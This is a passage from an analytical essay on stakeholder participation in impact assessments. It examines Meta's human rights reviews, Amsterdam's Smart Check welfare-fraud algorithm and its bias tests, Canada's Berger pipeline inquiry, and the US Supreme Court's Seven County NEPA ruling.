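Meta published BSR's findings in September 2022, and rights groups commended the publication in a joint statement on Human Rights Watch's site (2022). Marwa Fatafta of Access Now said the group now had "the receipts to prove" that Meta's censorship was fundamentally biased. That claim went somewhat further than BSR's findings, but Fatafta had a public document to cite, while the Indian groups had nothing comparable.

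BSR made 21 recommendations. In its initial response, Meta accepted ten, accepted four in part, and said it was studying another six. According to Lawfare, the only one it declined was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. As with the India summary, Meta added that publishing its response did not mean it agreed with the findings.

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The 16 include four that Meta had already carried out before the review, and its definition of "complete" includes recommendations it committed to implement only in part. Still, some changes directly addressed causes BSR had identified. In November 2024, for example, Meta launched a system that sends each Arabic post to the reviewers most likely to understand its dialect.

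Meta gave up on tracking how much content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without those figures, a later reviewer would struggle to tell whether Meta protects some groups less well than others.

### Can a broad assessment investigate everything?

A defender of the India assessment could say that no broad study can investigate every allegation. Foley Hoag had to consider free expression, hate speech, privacy and physical security in a huge country with many languages, during a pandemic. A proper test of political bias would compare how Meta treated similar posts by BJP politicians and their opponents, and would need records of who made each decision. BSR's task was easier in one respect, because it looked at a single crisis.

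Assessors who cannot cover everything should start with the most serious risks. Meta's own criteria for seriousness are scale, scope, likelihood and how hard the harm is to undo. The complaint about bias ranked high on most of them. Several interviewees had raised it, it concerned Facebook's largest market by users, and it involved calls for violence. BSR's review also suggests that a partial answer was feasible. Meta had set up that review as a rapid exercise rather than a full impact assessment, and BSR finished it in about seven months, while Foley Hoag's research took fifteen.

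The defence fails for what happened afterwards. If the assessment was too broad to settle the question, Meta could have commissioned a narrower study. In 2023 a shareholder proposal from Ekō asked for one. Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) gives its text, which called for a nonpartisan assessment of alleged political entanglement and biased moderation in India. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis backed it, according to Inc42's *Meta Shareholders Call For Assessment Of Alleged Biased Operations In India*, but Meta advised shareholders to vote against it. It won 4.61% of the vote, as PRI's *Assessing Allegations of Biased Operations in India at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records. (Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through special shares, so support among other shareholders was higher than that.)

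The main difference between the two reviews was probably that the Oversight Board had publicly raised the question of bias, in writing, before BSR started work. Meta could have rejected the Board's recommendation, but once it had accepted, it would have been hard for it to publish a review that ignored bias. Two cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the greater commercial risk of offending India's government. Palestinians got their question answered because the Board, which is not an affected community but has some influence over Meta, had adopted it.

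Meta has since gone back to assessing some of its most important policy changes itself. In its report on 2025, Meta (2026) says that more than 615 outside stakeholders from 65 countries informed its policy work, but it presents no new independent assessment of any country. It still relies on a company-wide risk assessment from 2022. In January 2025, it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and began waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Meta says it assessed the risks of these changes beforehand but does not mention an outside assessor.

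Automation may soon make the question of bias more pressing. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes job cuts in May 2026 that included staff working on hate speech and disinformation. It also describes June reports that Meta planned to give 90% of content moderation to AI. Under that plan, a classifier that works poorly in one language would make more of the decisions about posts in that language, with fewer people to correct them.

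## Amsterdam: welfare recipients object to a fraud-detection algorithm

Unlike HireVue and Meta, Amsterdam's city government consulted the people affected before using its algorithm. It presented its plan for screening welfare applicants to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates and asked for formal advice. The council advised the city to stop, but the city changed some details and continued for another 20 months.

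Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) algorithm scored welfare applications to flag those that needed investigating. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm the Dutch government had used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a crude "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors. With Smart Check, officials hoped to show that a city could use an algorithm to detect fraud fairly.

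### What Smart Check did

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit them at home unannounced. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would see fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

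Smart Check combined 15 characteristics of each applicant into a risk score, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid characteristics such as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores are easier to explain than those of most machine-learning models. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a score above 0.56 triggered further checks on the application.

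The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which characteristics tended to go with errors. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that historical data contains historical biases. If caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model could learn that this group makes more errors. The city also admitted that labelling the past cases had involved subjective judgement. These cases also differed from ordinary ones, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

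### Asking how and asking whether

The city mostly treated the project's risks as faults to prevent. It carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, planned bias tests, and wrote instructions to stop staff from trusting the score too much. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare, whether or not the city had asked. City staff presented the Smart Check algorithm to the council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the 1970s, recalled that members wanted to know whether the algorithm was to their advantage or disadvantage. They remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote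 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it.

The city had asked how to make Smart Check fair, but the Participation Council questioned whether it should exist. When people object to how a system works, developers can usually change it, for example by removing a varior adjusting a threshold, and then test the result. If the objection is to having the system at all, developers have nothing to adjust, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. Public hearings on a pipeline or a railway can also end in advice not to build it.

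openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three concerns that the Participation Council raised. The first was bias through variables such as year of birth. Members argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and reduced the number of variables it had been considering, so on this point the advice clearly changed the design.

Members' second concern was that processing everyone's personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate. The city responded with "additional care" to demonstrate responsible use. This did not address their objection, because Smart Check still scored applicants using data on their address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits.

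Members also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city did better on transparency than on control. It published a description of Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register and told applicants about it on the application form. They could opt out, but none did, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article in a Dutch law journal. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved the project. Applicants may not have minded, may not have noticed the option, or may have feared that using it would look suspicious.

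The elected members of the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote.

Çapkurt explains that the highest Dutch court for social security cases lets municipalities use risk profiles to select whom to check, as long as they can tell people why they were selected. It is unclear whether Amsterdam gave applicants that explanation when Smart Check flagged them.

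### How many people would it wrongly flag?

In its letter, the Participation Council argued that using the algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. An example with invented error rates shows why a low rate of fraud matters.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 30 of them (3%) commit fraud. A system catches 60% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

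0.60 × 30 = 18 fraudsters found,

0.10 × 970 = 97 honest people flagged.

The system flags 115 people, and 97 of them (84%) have done nothing wrong. Even with an error rate of 10%, most flags are mistakes because honest applicants far outnumber fraudsters. Making the system fair in the city's sense would spread those 97 mistakes evenly between men and women or between Dutch and foreign applicants, but it would not reduce their number.

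The real Smart Check looked for significant errors, not only fraud, and errors are more common. If 30% of the same 1,000 applicants had made a significant error, the same system would correctly flag 180 people and wrongly flag 70, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be correct. The 3% figure therefore makes Smart Check look less accurate than it probably was. But checking someone's bank records is harder to justify when they may only have filled in a form wrongly than when the aim is to stop fraud.

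On proportionality, the city also replied that caseworkers were already flagging honest people, and that an algorithm that did so less often would spare some of them an investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Algorithm Register, makes this argument. It is a good argument if the city must screen applicants for suspicion somehow and the algorithm is more accurate. Members of the Participation Council doubted that the algorithm was worth it, and van der Vliet has said they always thought the existing process was discriminatory as well.

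### What counted as fair

The city had to choose a definition of fairness before it could test for bias. It chose to compare groups by the share of all their members who were wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so no group should bear more of that harm than another.

Other definitions are just as respectable and can give the opposite answer. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the city's original model:

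| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

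The second and third rows differ only in the denominator. On the city's measure, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had given no cause for investigation, they were 70% more likely. The gap is wider because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate (about 40%, against 53% of the Dutch). If a correction brought both groups to 14% on the city's measure and those proportions stayed the same, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have a 35% chance of being wrongly flagged, and an honest Dutch applicant a 26% chance. The city would have met its own standard of fairness, but I doubt that many honest non-Dutch applicants would have considered the result fair.

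When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure of fairness generally widens it on another, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. City officials made that decision, and the Participation Council had stopped engaging with the project by the time the first test results arrived.

### Before and after the correction

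In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It had no access to nationality or gender, so it must have picked up these differences through other characteristics.

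The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave cases with errors less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one. For cases without errors, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and the characteristics that non-Western applicants tended to share. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

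The correction did not help men, who were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap. The city did not know this because it had never tested whether the model treated applicants with children differently. Lighthouse Reports discovered it by writing its own tests, which the city ran on the confidential data. Parenthood had been a risk factor in the old Fraud Scorecard, so parents were an obvious group to check.

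Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, had a more general objection. Even if the model treated migrants fairly on average, he wrote, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Testers can always divide people into smaller groups, but each group then contains fewer cases, which makes bias against it harder to detect.

### The 2023 pilot

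The city then tried Smart Check on live applications. It scored 1,582 of them and flagged 408, about one in four. Staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator.

Smart Check's bias returned in the opposite direction. The algorithm was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also treated women and Dutch applicants worse. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the change.

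The city described its bias analysis as inconclusive, which could be fair given so few cases. Suppose that 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women had applied. (Both assumptions are invented.) A 22% gap would then mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. If the model treated the sexes identically, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The pilot gave good reason to worry about bias but did not prove it.

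Sources disagree more sharply about whether Smart Check worked. openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives. Çapkurt, citing a letter from the alderman to the city council, also reports that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted one. A second Lighthouse Reports article, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, calls the pilot "both biased and ineffective".

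Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. Smart Check flagged many people, but the staff with the checklist could drop a case before it reached an investigator. Counting wrongful flags will therefore give a higher number than counting wrongful investigations.

The pilot was also poorly designed to show whether Smart Check was better than the caseworkers. Caseworkers no longer did the first screening on their own, so the city had no independent human decisions on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application in parallel, but Çapkurt and the register describe staff checking applications that the model had already flagged.) Any claim that Smart Check did better must rest on a comparison with earlier applications, and I would not put much weight on it. The journalists' harsher verdict also has a weakness, since Lighthouse Reports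 thinks the threshold for flagging applications was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, though it might not have removed the bias.

The accounts also give different dates for the pilot. The register lists the planned dates, April to July 2023, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Çapkurt, who cites the city's final evaluation, and openresearch.amsterdam both give April to August. *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, but this must be a mistake. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. The final evaluation dates from that December, and his letter about it from 23 January 2024. On 17 April 2024 the council agreed not to extend or develop Smart Check any further.

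### Was the Participation Council right?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal. He joined the project after the group had withdrawn, but his prediction is probably correct, since three meetings and the removal of age had not changed the members' minds.

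That doesn't mean their advice deserved less weight. Their letter cited fundamental rights and a rate of fraud, and calling them emotional answers neither point. If no redesign could have satisfied them, that was a reason to put the question to the city council in 2022, before the city spent more on improving the model. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Van der Vliet was not surprised by the pilot's results, and said that the possibility of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the algorithm. The pilot bore out the Participation Council's concern about discrimination, although the bias ran against Dutch applicants, which most people would not have guessed. The pilot did not test the Council's argument about proportionality, which would have applied equally to an algorithm that treated every group alike.

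The testing also deserves credit. After the correction, Smart Check looked fair on the measure the city had chosen, and only the live pilot revealed that this fairness had not lasted. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it. At the pilot's pace, that would have added more than twice as many applications as the pilot had covered, and perhaps given a firmer answer on bias. Groot Wassink refused because he could not have justified an algorithm with enormous bias. The city stopped because Smart Check had failed the city's own test. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued without resolving the question of proportionality.

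openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development, and that politicians' concerns in the end reflected those of the Participation Council. The first part is fair as far as the variables go. The second is harder to judge, because de Zwart had also told the city to stop in early November 2023, a few weeks before the alderman did. His advice combined both kinds of objection. He thought the algorithm carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

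De Zwart also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living, the burden on recipients of documenting every change in their circumstances, and the distrust they feel from officials. People who ask whether a system should exist tend to bring up such alternatives, but a bias test does not cover them because it compares one version of the system with another or with the current process.

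On Arnstein's ladder, this was still consultation or, at best, placation. The Participation Council had a formal right to advise but no veto. Withdrawing was the strongest protest its members had, but it meant that none of them were there when the city chose which groups to test. A member who knew about mothers on welfare might well have asked about parents.

### Back to the caseworkers

Bias remained after the city stopped Smart Check, because applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city made this comparison after March 2022, and might never have learned of the caseworkers' bias if it had followed the advice given that month. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI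 to a higher standard than human staff.

There are reasons to judge an algorithm somewhat differently. One faulty algorithm applies the same mistake to every application in the city, and Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" when someone tried to correct it. But no screening method could meet the alderman's standard. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty", which, as Çapkurt points out, nobody can ever do. It is more useful to ask how much bias is acceptable, and of what kind.

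In a 2024 draft letter from the municipality of Amsterdam to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman wrote that the municipality could not prevent bias because every person has it. The letter announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Records of past investigations cover only people whom somebody already suspected, so they reveal little about the errors that caseworkers overlook in everyone else. Random checks would provide a comparison, but they also mean investigating people whom nobody suspects.

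By then the Participation Council no longer existed. The city council had abolished it on 24 January 2024, the day after the alderman's letter about the pilot. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the consultation system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. For the time being, the city would consult organisations representing welfare recipients, though no bylaw required it to.

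A new advisory council has since replaced the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of the new council's maximum of twelve seats for clients or representatives of client organisations. The bylaw bars former members of the Participation Council from joining, which keeps out the people who advised against Smart Check. It also bars former members of the new council, so the rule is probably a limit on repeat terms.

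## Environmental assessment: a Canadian pipeline and an American railway

Amsterdam had been designing Smart Check for about two years before it asked welfare recipients for advice. Environmental law tries to bring outsiders in earlier. Before anyone studies the effects of a pipeline or a railway, a public body asks what the study should cover. This step, called scoping, has been routine in the United States for decades.

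### From notice to lawsuit

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, applies when a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Most get only a brief review. If a project may do significant harm, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, usually in these steps:

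1. The agency publishes a notice describing the project and announcing the study.
2. Anyone may comment on which effects and alternatives the agency should study. Agencies often hold meetings near the site.
3. The agency decides what to include and usually records its choice in a scoping document.
4. Its staff, or consultants whom the applicant often pays, carry out the study. Agencies have traditionally published a draft and answered comments on it in the final version.
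5. If the agency approves the project, opponents can ask a federal court to rule that the study left out something the law required.

NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 summary that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" action. A court can cancel an approval that rests on an inadequate study, but it cannot order the agency to reduce the damage. Opponents of a project therefore have to argue that the study was incomplete, which is why so many American lawsuits about pipelines and railways are about what the study should have covered.

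### Berger decides what his inquiry will cover

Canada had no such statute in 1974, when a consortium called Arctic Gas applied to build a gas pipeline through the far north-west. The pipeline, estimated to cost $7 billion, would carry gas from Alaska and the Mackenzie River delta to southern Canada and the United States. The government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, to hold an inquiry first.

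Under his terms of reference, he was to report on the "terms and conditions that should be imposed" on any right of way, considering the pipeline's social, environmental and economic effects on the region. On a narrow reading, his job was to advise on how to build the pipeline, on the assumption that it would be built. But the terms also referred to government guidelines from 1972, which were based on the expectation that an oil pipeline would follow the gas pipeline along the same corridor, and perhaps a railway and power lines as well.

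Berger began by asking how he should conduct the inquiry. He wrote to the company, Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, municipalities and the local chamber of commerce, and held public hearings in Yellowknife, Inuvik, Whitehorse and Ottawa. His rulings of July 1974, reprinted for the public in *Preliminary Materials* (Knowles and Waddell, 1975), served as a scoping document.

Berger's most important ruling allowed the Dene, Inuit and Métis organisations to argue that the government should grant no right of way until it had settled their land claims. Arctic Gas objected that Berger could recommend only conditions for the company to carry out. Berger replied that he had to consider the pipeline's effects on the people of the North, and that the government could make a settlement its own condition for going ahead. He ruled only that the Indigenous organisations were entitled to make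 the argument, not that they were right. Amsterdam had answered a similar objection with design changes, but Berger's ruling made delaying the project a possible answer from the start.

He dealt with the other disputes in the same document, giving reasons for each:

| Disputed subject | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A later oil pipeline | Included | The guidelines treated the route as a corridor |
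| Gas fields, and the smaller pipelines connecting them | Included, though other companies would build them | They were obviously part of the same system |
| Dams to power the pipeline's pumps | Included if the plan proved serious | They would exist partly to serve the pipeline |
| Other ways of transporting the gas | Included only as a comparison | They mattered only if they helped him set conditions |
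| Gas producers' profits and taxes | Excluded | Parliament sets taxes and royalties |
| Effects on Canada's whole economy | Excluded | His terms covered regional effects |

No party got everything it wanted. The Canadian Arctic Resources Committee, an environmental group, had asked Berger to consider the producers' revenue. Arctic Gas wanted him to hurry because an American company was planning a rival route, but he refused to shorten anyone's hearing for that reason. The Indigenous organisations wanted him to finish the village hearings before the experts testified, but he decided to alternate between the two so that villagers could answer what the experts had said about them.

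### Two kinds of hearing

At the formal hearings in Yellowknife, 300 experts gave evidence and lawyers cross-examined them. Each major participant had to list every relevant study it held, and the others could ask for copies. The government had spent about $15 million on its studies and the industry about $50 million, so this rule gave the company's critics access to research they could never have afforded. Berger could compel disclosure but never needed to.

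Berger also travelled to 35 communities, where he heard almost 1,000 people (Berger, 1977, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*). He stayed in each place until everyone who wanted to speak had done so. Company representatives came too, and when they thought people had misunderstood the project, they gave a short presentation instead of cross-examining them. The public broadcaster, CBC, reported each day's evidence in English and six Indigenous languages.

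None of this would have worked as well if only the companies could pay for lawyers and research. On Berger's recommendation, the government funded groups that met five conditions. Berger required each group to

- represent a clear interest that the inquiry ought to hear,
- show that separate representation would add something substantial,
- have a record of commitment to that interest,
- lack enough money of its own, and
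- have a definite plan for the funds and be able to account for them.

The groups then decided for themselves how to spend the money. They included the chamber of commerce and the association of municipalities as well as Indigenous and environmental organisations, so the government was not funding only the pipeline's opponents.

The participants received $1,773,918, about 36% of the $4.9 million in public money spent by March 1977. Later costs, mainly for publishing the report, took the total above $5.3 million. During the hearings, Berger had put the inquiry's cost so far at about 0.01% of the pipeline's. The final figure was closer to 0.08%. The participants' funding was also small compared with the $50 million of industry research they had to examine.

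Later Canadian funding for public participation has been uneven. In 2013 the National Energy Board, the federal energy regulator, offered $1.5 million to participants in the hearing on the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion. By July 2014 it had allotted about $2.4 million, and 250 participants had not yet applied, according to its *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing*. British Columbia's assessment office encouraged two community groups to take part in assessments but said it could not fund them. The groups raised money privately and relied on a charity's help to prepare their reports on the Tenas coal project, according to West Coast Environmental Law (2023).

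### What the villagers knew

Berger's best example of what local testimony added is the Porcupine caribou herd, at least 110,000 animals that ranged across the northern Yukon and into Alaska. Biologists described its migrations and calving grounds. Anthropologists explained how much people depended on it, and doctors described what would happen to their health if they stopped eating caribou. Villagers spoke of the herd as their food, their link with the past and their security for the future. A biologist could predict that the herd would shrink, but all of this evidence was needed to work out what that would mean for the people who depended on it.

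Some of the local evidence was more technical. Berger used evidence from Inuit hunters as well as biologists to assess how vulnerable Beaufort Sea wildlife was. He also said residents had improved his understanding of oil spills and of how drifting ice gouges the seabed. People in the villages described in detail where they hunted, trapped and fished, which added to the maps Indigenous organisations had presented at Yellowknife.

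This account comes from Berger himself, who had every reason to think well of his method. He does not identify a technical prediction that the experts got wrong and a hunter corrected. His evidence about what people wanted is stronger. Some critics claimed that Indigenous leaders did not speak for their people, or had told them what to say. That was hard to maintain after hundreds of people had spoken in their own villages, and Berger noted that nobody who had attended the community hearings made the claim.

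### Ten years' delay

In his first volume, published in May 1977, Berger recommended against ever building a pipeline across the northern Yukon, where it would threaten the caribou. He thought a pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley was environmentally feasible but should wait ten years so that the government could settle the land claims first. He did not set out the detailed terms and conditions he had been asked for until the second volume. He rejected the idea that enough studies and conditions can make any project safe, however large.

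The government turned down Arctic Gas and agreed with the United States on a route along the Alaska Highway instead. It also accepted the ten-year delay, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*. The inquiry was not the only reason for these decisions, since the National Energy Board, which had held its own hearings on Canada's gas supplies and needs, reached similar conclusions that July. Berger thought that his environmental proposals had won wide support but that many people had misunderstood what he said about land claims.

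The inquiry's longer-term effects were probably more important. Abele, in *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry*, calls the inquiry an important moment in a "peaceful revolution" that moved Indigenous people in northern Canada from the margins to the centre of political life. The Inuvialuit, the Inuit of the western Arctic, settled their claim in 1984, and other groups followed. A later plan for a Mackenzie Valley pipeline made an Indigenous group a part-owner. It won federal approval in 2011, but the companies abandoned it in 2017 for commercial reasons.

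Even in Berger's inquiry, the villagers had no veto. Berger told a meeting in Yellowknife that the elected government would decide, and that his job and theirs was to make sure it listened to the North first. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, as the HireVue audit does. But Berger's participants helped decide which questions the inquiry would examine, had money for their own experts, and could read the company's studies and everything the inquiry heard.

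### A railway and the oil it would carry

The American case concerns a question that Berger answered in 1974, whether a study of one project should cover the other projects it makes possible. Seven Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to connect the remote, oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. Trains would carry crude oil to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021.

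Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, sued. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them that the Board had left out too much. It objected mainly to the treatment of two effects:

- **upstream**, the harm from additional oil drilling in the basin once producers had a cheaper way to ship their oil;
- **downstream**, the harm from additional refining on the Gulf Coast.

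The court cancelled the approval. The counties appealed to the Supreme Court, where the federal government took their side, as Kranz and Perls (2025) report.

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court found that the appeals court had shown the Board too little deference and had wrongly required it to study projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. *The Future of NEPA Review* (2025) reports that judges must now defer substantially to an agency on how far to pursue a project's indirect effects and whether to analyse other projects at all.

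The ruling still requires agencies to consider some effects beyond the construction site. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, accepted that a project's own effects may appear far away or years later, for example when polluted water flows down a river and harms fish. The ruling lets the agency decide whether to study drilling or refining as well, and makes it much harder for anyone else to overrule that decision.

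### Was the Court right?

Kavanaugh's practical argument was that because courts had demanded more and more analysis, fewer projects reached "the finish line" or even "the starting line", and those that did cost more, SCOTUSblog reports. Construction of the railway, for example, had not begun three and a half years after the Board approved it. Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA* quotes his complaint that opponents, not all of them motivated by concern for the environment, used the law to stop or slow construction.

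But most of the delay after 2021 came from the lawsuit, which was largely about what the Board had left out. Studying the oil wells at the start might have taken a few more months and avoided some of that delay. Instead, agencies have learned to write enormous reports in the hope that judges will find nothing missing, so the 3,600 pages are weak evidence of a thorough study.

Kavanaugh also argued that the Board has no authority over oil wells or refineries. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court ends the abuse of NEPA—and encourages the abundance agenda* asks why an agency should analyse something it cannot control and knows little about. A drilling forecast depends on oil prices, leases and other companies' plans, and the Board has no expertise in any of them.

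The obvious reply is that the railway exists to carry the oil. The Court credits the railway with bringing jobs and economic development to the basin, and much of that benefit depends on shipping oil out by train. It seems odd to count the oil income, but not the pollution, as a result of the railway. Berger faced almost the same problem with the gas fields, which Arctic Gas would not own, and reached the opposite conclusion. However, he had broader terms of reference and was advising a government that could regulate both the pipeline and the wells.

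Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Under an earlier ruling, an agency is not responsible for harm it could not lawfully have prevented. In her view, the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway over harm people might cause with the oil, so studying that harm could not have affected its decision. SCOTUSblog reports that she criticised the majority for relying on policy considerations.

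Sotomayor's approach would have been the better rule, because it ties the scope of a study to what the decision-maker can do with the findings. An agency with the legal power to refuse a project because of its indirect harm would have to study that harm. Under the majority's rule, such an agency has much more freedom to leave it out. But her approach could still exclude information that people who live near a refinery, or members of Congress thinking about changing the Board's powers, may want even if the Board cannot use it.

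Critics have also questioned the deference. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, mocks the majority for discovering "all of a sudden" that sweeping deference to agencies is a bedrock principle. Only a year earlier, the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear laws mean. The majority answered that interpreting a law is a job for judges, while deciding how much detail a report needs is a practical judgement. That distinction is reasonable for questions of detail, but less convincing when the agency's judgement removes an entire category of harm.

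### Scoping rules since the decision

A presidential order had already set out a plan in January 2025 to move responsibility for NEPA rules to individual agencies, according to the American Planning Association's *Federal Impacts*. The White House council that had written the government-wide regulations then withdrew them, and agencies began replacing them with their own procedures. Several agencies made it optional to invite comments on a draft environmental impact statement.

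The right to comment at the beginning has a firmer basis, because since 2023 NEPA itself has required an agency that announces an impact statement to ask the public about alternatives, effects and relevant research. People can still propose that a study cover oil drilling, but after Seven County they have little chance of persuading a court that the agency should have accepted the proposal. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the ruling and the new regulations together give individual agencies more authority over scope. Under a future administration, agencies could use that authority to study more.

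Early figures suggest that agencies are winning. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 13 cases published after the decision and gave agencies a success rate of 92%, but it also describes one defeat and one partial victory, which would leave 11 clear wins, or 85%. Thirteen cases are too few to show how much the ruling changed, especially since agencies often won before it. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts 18 NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, and environmental plaintiffs lost all of them.

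### Does taking part change anything?

Court statistics cannot be used to determine whether comments affect an agency's plans. An agency may change its plans after reading comments, in which case nobody sues, or it may ignore every comment and still win in court.

The largest attempt at an answer, Thomas Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), pooled 239 published case studies of environmental decisions in which people outside government had taken part. Readers scored each case on a standard form. In most cases, they found evidence that participants had made the decision better than it would otherwise have been, or had contributed new information or ideas. More intensive processes, such as negotiations among a fixed group over many meetings, tended to do better than ordinary public hearings.

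The method probably makes participation look more effective than it is. Researchers are more likely to write up an interesting process than a dull hearing that changed nothing, and the readers had to rely on the original researchers' opinion of what would have happened without participation. Officials may also choose intensive methods when they are already willing to compromise. Because the study covers many kinds of environmental decision, it provides little evidence about scoping in particular.

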